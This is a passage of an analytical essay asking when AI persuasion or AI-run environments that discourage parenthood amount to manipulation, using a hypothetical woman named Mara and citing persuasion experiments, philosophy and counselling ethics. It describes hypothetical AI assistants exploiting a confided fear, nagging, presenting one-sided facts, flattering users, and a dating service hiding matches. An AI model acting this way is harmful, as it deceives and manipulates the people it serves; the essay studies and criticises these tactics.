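The loss could also be larger, because each person who withdraws may leave someone else without a partner. Suppose 3 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women withdraw, independently of whom they would have ended up with. Then 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent, of the couples who would have formed could still do so. If none of the people left without a partner found someone else, the rate would be about 1.51. In practice many of them would find each other, so the loss should be between the loss in that case and the simple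 estimate, unless people still looking become discouraged and give up.

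## When does AI persuasion against having children become manipulation?

An AI companion can keep Mara single without ever mentioning children. An AI adviser would leave her childless by changing her mind, and people often change each other's minds legitimately.

Suppose Mara decides against having a child after talking with an AI assistant. The assistant may have openly argued that having children is wrong, or told her only true things, all of which count against having children. It may have played on a fear she once confided to it, or brought up the subject every few days for months although she never asked. Her decision is the same in all four cases, so only the way she reached it can show whether the assistant manipulated her.

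### An honest argument with an unwelcome conclusion

Suppose Mara asks for the strongest case against having children, and the assistant gives her Benatar's asymmetry argument:

1. If a person exists, that person's pains are bad and that person's pleasures are good.
2. If the person never exists, the absence of the pains is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it.
3. The absence of the pleasures isn't bad, because nobody is there to miss them.
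4. So never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and the pleasures of existing are no real advantage over never existing.
5. Every life contains some pain, so coming into existence is always a harm.

Benatar supports the asymmetry by pointing out that it explains things most people believe. They think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly, but don't think anyone has a duty to have a happy one. They also feel sorry for people who suffer in distant countries, but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on Mars.

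Critics reply that a duty not to harm people could be stronger than a duty to benefit them, which would explain the first pair of beliefs without the asymmetry. They also ask why the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists, if the absence of pleasure can't be bad then. The argument also implies that a blissful life containing a single pinprick would still be a harm to the person who lived it. Benatar accepts this, and adds that real lives contain far more pain than people admit.

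Mara could object that the argument is bleak, that it's wrong, or that she wishes she had never asked, but none of these objections would mean that the assistant manipulated her. The assistant said which side it was arguing for, set out each step so that she could reject it, and would have given her the critics' replies if she had asked. The argument doesn't need to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, because an honest persuader can be mistaken. Philosophers dispute whether Benatar's argument is sound.

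It's less clear what honesty requires of a language model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion exclude appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. A model may not accept any reasons, and it can defend Benatar or his critics equally fluently. This doesn't matter much if Mara asked for one side of the case, just as it doesn't matter much whether a law tutor believes an argument that a student asked to hear. It would matter if the company that made the assistant had secretly instructed it to talk people out of parenthood. The philosopher Radim Belohrad, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, thinks manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. The company would be doing that even if the assistant recited the same five steps.

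### How AI persuades

Few people would change their lives because of a five-step argument. In experiments on political opinions, AI systems have persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Two other techniques, appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their experiences, were less persuasive than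 the simple instruction.

This reduced accuracy. Of more than 466,000 claims checked, 81 per cent were rated accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, only 62 per cent were rated accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent when it had other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent for an average setting. People don't seem to have been persuaded by the falsehoods themselves. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model that makes more claims runs out of well-supported ones.

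Human experts don't do as well. For Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the people to beat included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These are the results for political opinions, in points on the same kind of scale:

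| Who argued | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

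Participants' sense of whether a persuader had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

### True facts that all point one way

A system that can produce 37 claims in a quarter of an hour could mislead Mara without saying anything false. Suppose forty facts bear on whether she should have a child. If she drew ten at random and nine counted against it, she would have reason to think most of the other thirty did too. But an assistant that looks only for facts against having children can find ten whether the forty include ten such facts or thirty-five. Its ten facts would show her only that at least ten of the forty count against having a child, although they would feel like much stronger evidence.

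So the assistant tells her, truthfully, that mothers' earnings usually fall after a first birth, that babies disrupt their parents' sleep and that childcare is expensive. It leaves out how much the loss of earnings varies between jobs and countries, that the sleepless period ends, and that many parents consider their children the best thing in their lives.

Whether this is manipulation depends largely on what Mara asked for. If she asked for the case against having children, she got it, and she knew the facts would be selected, just as everyone in court knows which side a barrister represents. If she asked what she ought to consider, she had reason to expect both sides, and the assistant misled her about the balance. Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation covers the second case, because it includes getting people to pay too much attention to something less relevant to the choice. The Stanford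 Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that nutrition labels contain only accurate information but may still steer shoppers towards health and away from taste.

An assistant can't mention everything, so an omission is not manipulative in itself. If manipulation requires an intention, as some accounts hold, then an assistant that happened to pick up a gloomy tone from its training data is not manipulative either. Mara could still complain that she got poor advice. One way to tell whether an omission is systematic is to reverse the question. If someone says she is leaning against children and asks what she might be missing, an even-handed assistant should mention what it left out for Mara.

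### A fear she had confided

Mara once told the assistant that her sister had nearly died in childbirth. Now, whenever Mara mentions children, the assistant describes her sister's bleeding in detail and asks whether she could put her parents through that again.

Fear and guilt can be appropriate. If Mara's sister's complication runs in families, a good doctor would tell Mara, even if it frightened her, but would also tell her how likely it was. In rich countries, far fewer than one birth in a thousand kills the mother. The assistant leaves out that figure and repeats the story because it upsets her. This inflates her fear far beyond the danger, and the assistant adds pressure by making her feel responsible for her parents' distress. This is manipulation on nearly every account, and would be even if every detail about her sister were accurate.

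Fitting arguments to the individual has had only a small measured effect so far, though people often worry that AI will learn exactly what frightens each person and say it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for holding it. They trained others on this information plus nine personal and political details, such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, much less than an instruction to use facts added.

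This is only partly reassuring for Mara. A paragraph about why someone opposes a tax is very different from a year of late-night confidences, and few people fear a transport policy as much as she fears childbirth. The experiments also measured what increased persuasion on average, so they could miss the effect of guilt about a sister, which would work only on someone with a sister like hers. Influence can also be manipulative without being effective. If the assistant keeps bringing up her sister and Mara ignores it, the assistant has still tried to exploit her fear.

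Pointing out such tactics during the conversation seems to help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some saw notices that named the manipulative tactics in its replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no notices. In an earlier interview study, one participant said the labels identified a push they had felt but couldn't explain.

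The result suggests a rough test for Mara's conversations. An honest argument should stay persuasive when she is told who is making it and why, while an appeal to her fears should lose much of its force once she sees how it works. But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it can't show whether the same notices would also put people off an honest adviser. Research cited in the debater study suggests that disclosing only that a machine wrote a message does not make it less persuasive.

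### The adviser that won't drop the subject

In the last conversation, the assistant gives Mara decent arguments against having children, along with the counterarguments, and never exaggerates or mentions her sister. A few days later it does so again. She tells it she would rather think about this on her own, but it sends her another article the following week.

Mara can reasonably object to this even if every message would be acceptable by itself. Marcia Baron has suggested that manipulativeness is an Aristotelian vice of excess, concerning how much, how and for what ends one tries to influence other people. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, such as when a drunken guest is about to drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this can't be a definition of manipulation, using a case very like Mara's. If someone keeps offering rational arguments to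 a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want them, he influences her too much but doesn't seem to manipulate her.

So the better complaint is that the assistant is intruding on a decision that belongs to Mara. The intrusion becomes manipulation if repetition gets her to agree when the arguments couldn't. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has observed that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If Mara says "fine, no children" because she is tired of the subject, the assistant has nagged her into it, as a teenager nags a parent into buying a phone.

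A company that wanted to change people's minds about children would have a reason to repeat itself, because the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the political experiments again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, add to it, or annoy people into disagreeing.

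### From changed opinions to births

All these experiments measured political opinions. Even if AI shifted opinions about parenthood as much, the effect on births would be hard to predict.

The scale is hard to interpret because an average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody agrees a little more with "I would be happier without children" and that nobody will act any differently. It doesn't mean that 13 people in a hundred have changed their plans.

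Success at changing people's opinions also may not predict success at getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions or give money to the organisations behind them. In the larger experiment, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment, though with so few points to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but was the worst of the eight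 for getting signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If decisions about children worked the same way, AI persuasion would most affect the behaviour of people already inclined against having them, many of whom would have remained childless anyway.

Signing a petition takes a minute, so the effects on larger commitments may differ. In the debater study's final experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

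To remain childless, Mara would have to stay persuaded, or at least not act on a change of mind, until she could no longer conceive. Over those roughly fifteen years, she might fall in love with someone who wants a family, hear from friends who have babies, or forget the argument. Some births are also unintended, so she could have a child even if she stayed persuaded.

But it may be easier to talk a single person out of having a child than into signing a petition, because she doesn't have to do anything afterwards. Making her a little less keen to look for a partner may be enough. An effect that wears off within a year would matter very little to Mara at 29, but at 41 it could be the reason she never has a child.

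### What do chatbots say about having children?

There seem to be no published audits of how often chatbots encourage or discourage people who ask whether to have a child, and no randomized trials of whether talking with an AI about parenthood affects people's intentions to have children. The closest evidence comes from research on other questions.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots over several turns of conversation, includes a sample exchange about whether children should be born. The chatbot mentions the joy and purpose that many people find in children, and calls the choice deeply personal. As the conversation goes on, it lists reasons why some people think having children isn't worthwhile, such as the expense, the loss of freedom and emotional exhaustion. Its last answers would look one-sided if read alone, but this may just reflect the user's questions, and a single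 exchange can't show what chatbots usually say.

More generally, chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a Stanford study in which eleven AI models took the user's side in personal questions 49 per cent more often than people did. More than 2,400 people then talked to agreeable or less agreeable chatbots. Those who got the agreeable ones became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, and tended to trust those chatbots more. If Mara tells a chatbot that she is probably too selfish to be a mother, it may kindly tell her that not having children is a valid choice. It may also congratulate a friend who says she can't wait for a baby. Across a population, this could strengthen people's existing leanings in both directions without moving the average much.

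Many people say they follow chatbots' advice. *Stop asking AI for life advice*, in Popular Science, describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which 2,302 people discussed a question with a version of ChatGPT for twenty minutes. Two weeks later, 75 per cent said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60 per cent for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and some people had probably already meant to do what the chatbot advised.

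Researchers could test advice about parenthood with a design like that of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations about feminism. Participants talked for up to twelve minutes with a model told to argue that feminism had gone too far, one told to argue that it had not gone far enough, or one with no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. In a trial about children, the model with no assigned position would be the most interesting, because it would show whether an ordinary assistant moves people in one direction without being told to. Researchers would have to follow participants for years to learn who became a parent.

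### Nondirective counselling

Genetic counsellors, who have conversations like Mara's with people who might pass on an inherited disease, have traditionally been taught to be nondirective. Suppose Mara and a partner both carry a gene variant that causes cystic fibrosis, so each child they conceived would have a one in four chance of the disease. A nondirective counsellor would explain that risk and what life with the disease is like now. She would go through the options, which include testing embryos, using a donor, adopting, accepting the risk and having no children. She would help them work out what mattered to them and support their choice, without recommending an option.

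The norm that genetic counselling should be nondirective developed largely in reaction to eugenics. In the first half of the twentieth century, eugenicists wanted to stop people they considered unfit from having children, and about thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation. Nazi Germany sterilised some 400,000 people. After the war, geneticists who advised families wanted to distance themselves from this history. The American geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counselling" in 1947, and the profession later borrowed the word "nondirective" from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who used it for therapy in which the client takes the lead. Similar rules exist elsewhere in reproductive medicine. For example, the US Congress has required pregnancy counselling in the federal family planning programme to be nondirective since the 1990s.

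Critics doubt that any genetic counsellor can be truly nondirective. The British geneticist Angus Clarke argued in 1991 that merely offering a prenatal test suggests that a sensible person would take it, and perhaps that she would end the pregnancy if the result were bad. In 1997, Susan Michie and colleagues analysed transcripts of genetic consultations and found that counsellors gave advice and expressed judgements in a typical session. Other critics think nondirectiveness can be unkind, because a frightened couple who ask "what would you do?" may feel abandoned if the counsellor just returns the question. Seymour Kessler, a psychologist who trained counsellors, replied in 1997 that nondirectiveness should mean strengthening clients' ability to decide for themselves. On his view, a counsellor can say quite a lot as long as she isn't trying to steer them towards a particular decision.

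Kessler's version is more useful for an AI adviser. It would allow the assistant to set out Benatar's argument when Mara asks, but not to choose facts for their effect on her or to keep bringing up her sister. Mara wants a child "someday", so an assistant that never told her how fertility declines during a woman's thirties would show the opposite vice that Baron describes. Under Kessler's version, it could tell her once, with figures, and then drop the subject if she wanted.

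An assistant that simply agreed with users wouldn't satisfy the norm. If Mara says she is too selfish to be a mother, a good counsellor would ask what makes her think so, whereas the chatbots in the Stanford study tended to take the user's side. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval may therefore have to accept less approval to make it nondirective.

A companion company has a more serious problem, because it may lose Mara as a customer if she starts a family, whereas a genetic counsellor normally earns the same whatever a couple decides. Mara would want to know about the company's financial interest before taking its product's advice, just as a patient would want to know that a surgeon owned the clinic.

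Human counsellors also answer to their profession if they push clients towards a decision. A chatbot can't be disciplined in this way, so the company that runs it would have to be accountable instead. A counsellor who lets a slight preference show may influence one couple, but a popular assistant would pass the same preference on to everyone who asked. The company would therefore need to check more than individual conversations, because the pattern might be visible only to someone who compared thousands of the assistant's answers.

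## Is redesigning the environment a form of manipulation?

An AI system could change Mara's options without changing her opinions. If it planned her city's housing, ran her dating service and processed applications for childcare, it could make her less likely to have a child without discussing the subject with her. It is harder to say whether this would be manipulation than whether a guilt trip would be, because people use "manipulation" for two different ways of getting someone to do something.

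### Tricks and traps

An example from Joel Rudinow's 1978 article on manipulation shows both. In the version retold in *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021), a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with some policemen, who have talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight, and the admitting officer agrees.

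Smith tricked the policemen into thinking he might kill himself, which Noggle calls psychological manipulation. The officer had heard the whole plan in advance and wasn't tricked, but Smith left the officer no workable way to refuse, which Noggle calls situational manipulation. Noggle compares the first kind to a trick, which gets people to pick one option while the others stay open, and the second to a trap, which closes options.

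The political scientist William Riker collected cases of situational manipulation in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He called the technique "heresthetic" and described it as "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, the chairman of a flying club arranges a series of votes so that the club leases the planes he prefers. A simplified version shows how this can work. Three members rank three planes:

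- Ann prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Bill prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Cath prefers C to A, and A to B.

If the club votes on A against B first, A wins by two votes to one, and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. Whichever plane the chairman holds back for the second vote wins, so he can get any result he likes without lying, even though every member votes sincerely.

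Smith changed the officer's decision, whereas the chairman didn't need to change anyone's. A dating service could likewise affect Mara without changing her decisions. If it showed her fewer people, she might still write to everyone she likes the look of, as she always has, but meet fewer people.

Some philosophers would not call any of this manipulation. Claudia Mills distinguishes changing the external features of a person's choice from changing the internal ones, and prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for some of the internal changes. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts how the person reaches decisions. On Raz's view, a city that stopped building family homes would not be manipulating Mara, even if its decision was wrong for other reasons.

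The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the line between changing someone's situation and influencing their mind is not always clear. Suppose Mara's flatmate says he will stop speaking to her if she goes on her date. This changes her situation, because she can no longer both go out and keep his friendship, but it also acts very directly on her feelings. In *Othello*, Iago changes Othello's situation only by planting a handkerchief, but he does it to make Othello believe something false.

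One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the influence would still work on someone who knew all about it and was thinking clearly. Othello wouldn't have taken the handkerchief as evidence if he had known how it got there. Mara still couldn't get a family flat if she knew why there were none. The flatmate's threat would also still work, so this test groups it with the traps, although most people would still call it manipulation. The test does help identify a remedy, because information can undo a trick, but someone has to reopen the options closed by a trap.

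### Nudges and the crowded train

Nudges are hard to classify as either redesigning the environment or manipulating people. A nudge predictably changes what people choose by changing how options appear, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in 2008. In the usual example, a cafeteria manager puts the salads at eye level and the crisps lower down, and customers eat more salad. The manager has moved only the food, and customers can still choose crisps. But the rearrangement works because of a psychological tendency to take what one notices first.

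Defenders of nudging point out that some option has to be at eye level. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, argues that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because governments and companies cannot avoid it and even the weather does it. In his view, people can reasonably object only to particular nudges. He adds that concern for people's welfare or autonomy often requires nudging them.

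The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers constantly bump into each other. As the doors are about to close, he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job onto the platform to make him late. Someone was bound to bump the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones for pushing him off the train.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has set out the defence more carefully. As Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, reconstructs it, the argument runs:

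1. A nudge influences people's choices only in ways that would have influenced them anyway.
2. An intervention that adds no new kind of influence does not wrong anyone.
3. So the nudge does not wrong anyone.

Critics can attack the first step by finding a morally important difference between the new influence and the old one, and Douglas discusses two candidates. The first is intention. A caterer who shelves food at random influences customers by accident, but one who arranges it to change what they eat does so deliberately. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold that such "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". The second is direction, since the old layout may have happened to suit a customer who came in wanting crisps, while the new one works against him.

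Douglas himself argues that the defence would also excuse influences that seem wrong. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for the taste of vegetables. Many people would think this wronged the customers. Yet blood sugar, hormones and other chemicals already influence what everybody wants to eat, so the spray only replaces some chemical influences with others. Like placing salads at eye level, it makes an accidental influence deliberate and changes its direction. Anyone who excuses the salad placement because it merely replaces one influence with another seems to have to excuse the spray as well.

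Mara's dating service has to show somebody's profile first. It could start with the people she is most likely to get on with, or with those most likely to keep her scrolling. Having to choose some order doesn't justify choosing the second. Thaler and Sunstein themselves proposed that a government should not use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining where it places its salads and lose very little, but a dating service that announced it was ranking people by how long they would keep its users single would lose customers quickly.

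### Four changes to Mara's city

Redesigning an environment can mean many different things, and four invented changes to Mara's surroundings raise quite different complaints.

| Change | Kind | What happens to her options | Would it still work if she knew all about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new AI companion is more fun than most dates | Offer | She gains one | Yes |
| Builders stop building homes for families | Deprivation | One becomes scarce and expensive | Yes |
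| Her dating service quietly shows her fewer good matches | Deception | Some disappear without her noticing | Only in part |
| Applications for childcare gain ten extra forms | Sludge | One becomes tedious to get | Often, because people put off forms |

The companion is an offer. Mara can ignore it and live as she did before, and if she prefers it to dating, nobody has misled her or taken anything away. Cinemas compete with pubs in the same way, by improving an alternative. An offer therefore usually gives her no grounds for complaint, but there are exceptions. Her other options may get worse if the people she would have met accept the same offer and stay at home. She may also find the companion harder to resist in the moment than she would like.

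The missing homes are a deprivation. Suppose a one-bedroom flat costs £1,000 a month to rent, and the shortage pushes the rent on a three-bedroom flat from £1,500 to £2,000. The extra rent for a family-sized home doubles, from £500 to £1,000 a month. Over eighteen years, the increase alone comes to £500 × 216 = £108,000. Mara may see this perfectly clearly and reasonably decide that she can't afford a child. (The American evidence suggests that changes in housing costs explain little of the recent fall in births, so this shows how a deprivation works, not how common it is.)

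If nothing about her reasoning has gone wrong, "manipulation" seems to be the wrong word, and it may weaken her case. A council accused of manipulating people can truthfully answer that it published all its plans. Her real complaint is that the council neglected the interests of people who want families. To answer that, the council has to explain what it built instead and why.

People can miss what a plan does even when it is published. The political theorist Andrew Sabl, whom Noggle discusses, uses the term "heresthetic overload" for a tactic in which politicians release huge amounts of information along with a summary slanted in their favor. Few outsiders have time to learn the procedures well enough to notice the tactic. A planning system could similarly hide the end of family housing in 9,000 pages on drainage and density. It would trap people by removing the homes, and would use the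 paperwork to trick them into not noticing.

The dating service combines the two more closely. Suppose it used to show Mara four good matches a month and now shows her one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a relationship. Her chance of finding a partner within a year has fallen from about 91 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁸) to about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). She has lost options, as she did with the housing. But she also naturally, and falsely, concludes from what she sees that hardly anyone suitable lives in her city, and after a few months she may stop looking.

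The service could do this without saying anything false. "Here are some people near you" would be true, although "Here are your best matches" would be a lie. But she pays the service to introduce her to people she might like, and its operators know she will take the list as an honest attempt to do that. Noggle suggests that tactics like gerrymandering may be objectionable because they turn rules meant for administration into a way of gaining power. The service similarly uses a list meant for matchmaking to keep subscribers. If she found out, she could stop blaming the city and try another service, but she would still have lost the year.

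An automatic system might arrive at this ranking without anyone wanting to deceive her, because subscribers who saw fewer good matches stayed longer. Whether this counts as deception depends on whether deception requires intent, which is disputed, but she is left with the same false impression either way.

Sunstein (2025), in *Scarcity and Attention*, defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork, that takes people's time or money and can be frustrating or humiliating. If each of the ten new forms puts off one applicant in twenty, only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) will finish, although no single form looks like much of an obstacle. Those who give up may want childcare as much as the others but have less time, and parents of small children seldom have much. Mara has no children yet, but her colleagues do, and their stories will affect what she expects parenthood to be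 like.

Sunstein calls sludge a form of manipulation. On Raz's view this looks like a mistake, because the forms make an option harder to take but leave people's reasoning alone. But it matters how much harder they make it. Suppose the forms take half an hour each, or five hours altogether, and a childcare place saves a family £4,000 a year. Filling them in is worth £800 an hour. Hardly anyone who gives up can have decided that the money wasn't worth the time. They put the forms off, lost track of them or missed a deadline. The forms deter people far more than the time they take would explain, because they exploit ordinary procrastination. That makes them a plausible case of manipulation if someone added them to deter people in this way, or didn't care that they would.

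If the forms instead required a document that Mara would have to take three weeks off work to obtain, giving up might be sensible. She would then have suffered a small deprivation, and calling her the victim of a trick would be misleading. Some forms are also worth having, since a nursery needs to know about allergies and a council may need proof that the applicant lives in the area. Sunstein recommends that institutions carry out regular "Sludge Audits", in which they list the burdens they impose and decide which to reduce. In such an audit, Mara's council would have to establish what each of the ten forms was for.

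### A Friday evening in numbers

A better companion could keep Mara at home against her own plans, even though it is only offered to her and is truthfully described. Economists model this as present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever one gets immediately. In the standard model, people multiply the value of everything that comes later by a fraction, β (beta).

Suppose an evening out would bring Mara a benefit of 6, nearly all of it later, through friendships and the chance of meeting a partner. Her β is 0.6, so when Friday evening comes, going out feels worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Staying in brings its benefit, *h*, that same evening, so *h* counts in full.

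On the previous Sunday, both evenings still lie in the future, so she discounts both equally. She compares 0.6 × 6 with 0.6 × *h*, which amounts to comparing 6 with *h*. There are three possibilities:

- If *h* is below 3.6, she plans to go out, and she goes.
- If *h* is between 3.6 and 6, she plans to go out, but on Friday she stays in.
- If *h* is above 6, she plans to stay in, and she does.

Better entertainment can carry her through all three ranges:

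| What she has at home | Worth tonight (*h*) | Sunday's plan | What she does on Friday | Loss by Sunday's reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old television repeats | 3 | Go out | Goes out | 0 |
| A good drama series | 4 | Go out | Stays in | 2 |
| An AI companion | 5.5 | Go out | Stays in | 0.5 |
| A much better companion | 7 | Stay in | Stays in | 0 |

Nobody has deceived her. The drama really is better than the repeats, and the companion is better than the drama. Yet improving her evenings at home from 3 to 4 left her worse off by her own reckoning, because she gave up a benefit of 6 to get 4. The loss is largest when *h* is just above 3.6, where the entertainment is barely good enough to keep her at home, and it shrinks as the entertainment gets better. Once *h* passes 6, she is better off than she was when she went out.

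Only the middle range supports a complaint. If she stays in because the companion is worth 7 to her, she has done what she thought best both on Sunday and on Friday, and someone who thinks she ought to get out more is disagreeing with her judgement. In the middle range, she can appeal to her own plan. This shows that something went wrong, but not that anyone wronged her. A bakery that smells nice isn't manipulating people on diets. The complaint against the company is stronger if it messages her at seven on Friday because its data show that she is most likely to change her mind then. On Noggle's Mistake Account, a company that got her to act against her better judgement in this way would be manipulating her.

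She stays in whether *h* is in the middle range or the top one, so an outside observer can't tell the two apart by watching her. One way to find out would be for the app to ask her on Sunday whether she would like it to lock itself on Friday evening. If *h* is 5.5 and she can predict her own behavior, she will accept, but if *h* is 7 she has no reason to. A company that offers this lock can learn which customers want to get away from the app. Removing the lock, or hiding it behind six menus, adds sludge to the option of leaving.

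Nudges can also help people stick to their plans, and *Nudges and Nudging* (Sunstein, 2025) lists correcting present bias among their uses. Suppose that at six o'clock her phone shows her the note she wrote on Sunday about why she wanted to go, and that this raises her β from 0.6 to 0.8 for the evening. Going out will then feel worth 4.8, so she will choose it over the drama series (4) but not over the companion (5.5). The reminder is easy to defend because she wrote it and it serves her plan. If she had planned to stay in, a reminder designed to push her out would need some other justification.

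The model depends on two assumptions that might not hold for Mara. The first is that her judgement on Sunday should take priority, but on Sundays she may forget how dull most dates are. The second is that the 0.6 reflects a bias, which it may not. If four dates in ten fall through, an evening out is worth 3.6 on average, and it is sensible to stay in for anything worth more. The sign of present bias is that her preference reverses as the evening approaches, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

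The top range doesn't rule out every complaint either. Suppose her friends start staying in with companions of their own, so that the benefit of an evening out falls from 6 to 4. The middle range now runs from 2.4 to 4, and her own companion, still worth 5.5, puts her above it instead of in it. She still stays in, but now she plans to. Her will and her companion haven't changed since last year. She has stopped acting against her own judgement only because the alternative got worse, and any complaint she has now is about what happened to the evenings out.

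### Away from what?

To say that an environment steers people away from parenthood implies a neutral baseline for comparison. There are several candidates for that baseline, and they conflict.

Suppose Mara's city builds 1,000 homes a year. In the last decade, 600 of them were big enough for a family. Surveys now suggest that 450 would match what residents want, and private builders left to themselves would build 300. The city's planning software settles on 400. Compared with the past, it has taken away 200 family homes, and compared with what residents want, it is 50 short. Compared with the market, it has added 100. So the same decision steers people away from parenthood by two standards and towards it by the third. (All these figures are invented.)

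The most obvious baseline, what would have happened without the AI system, already includes many influences. Mara's aunts ask her at every wedding when it will be her turn, the tax system may favour parents, and her employer may quietly pass over mothers for promotion. Douglas quotes a writer on nudges who says the status quo "contains patterns of influence that cannot be assumed to be innocent". If an AI companion helped Mara ignore her aunts, she would be less likely to have a child than she would be without it, but it would be odd to say it had wronged her.

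The past is not a neutral baseline either, because the comparison depends on the date chosen. In England and Wales, childlessness was nearly twice as common among women born in the early 1900s as among those born in the late 1970s. Critics who start from different generations will disagree about which level of childlessness needs explaining.

A third baseline is what Mara was going to do. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this a person's "putative will" and made it part of his definition of manipulation. Its advantage is that it belongs to her and not to her aunts or her city. But honest arguments also change what people were going to do, so a departure from her putative will doesn't by itself show that anything improper happened. Her will is also vague, since "someday" doesn't commit her to any particular year. And a girl who grows up in the redesigned city may never form a wish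 for children, perhaps because she has adjusted her wants to her surroundings, so there would be no wish to deflect.

If a city tried to be neutral by making it as easy to have children as not to, many people without children would see this as a push toward parenthood. Raising a child takes years of work whatever the city does, so making the two equally easy would require enormous help for parents.

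The choice of baseline even affects what counts as an offer. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is never to be beaten. Similarly, a subsidised family flat is a generous offer if Mara's city has no duty to house families, but if it has that duty, the flat is part of what the city already owed her.

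Riker thought the chairman of the flying club was excused because he "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda", so he might as well have used the one that suited him. This has some force when three friends are choosing a plane, but Noggle objects that it is much less convincing when Riker applies it to electoral districts. There may be no uniquely correct way to draw districts, but ways that leave a group of voters with hardly any say are worse than others. Similarly, no mix of housing is neutral between families and single people, but a city with almost no homes for families treats them badly by any reasonable standard.

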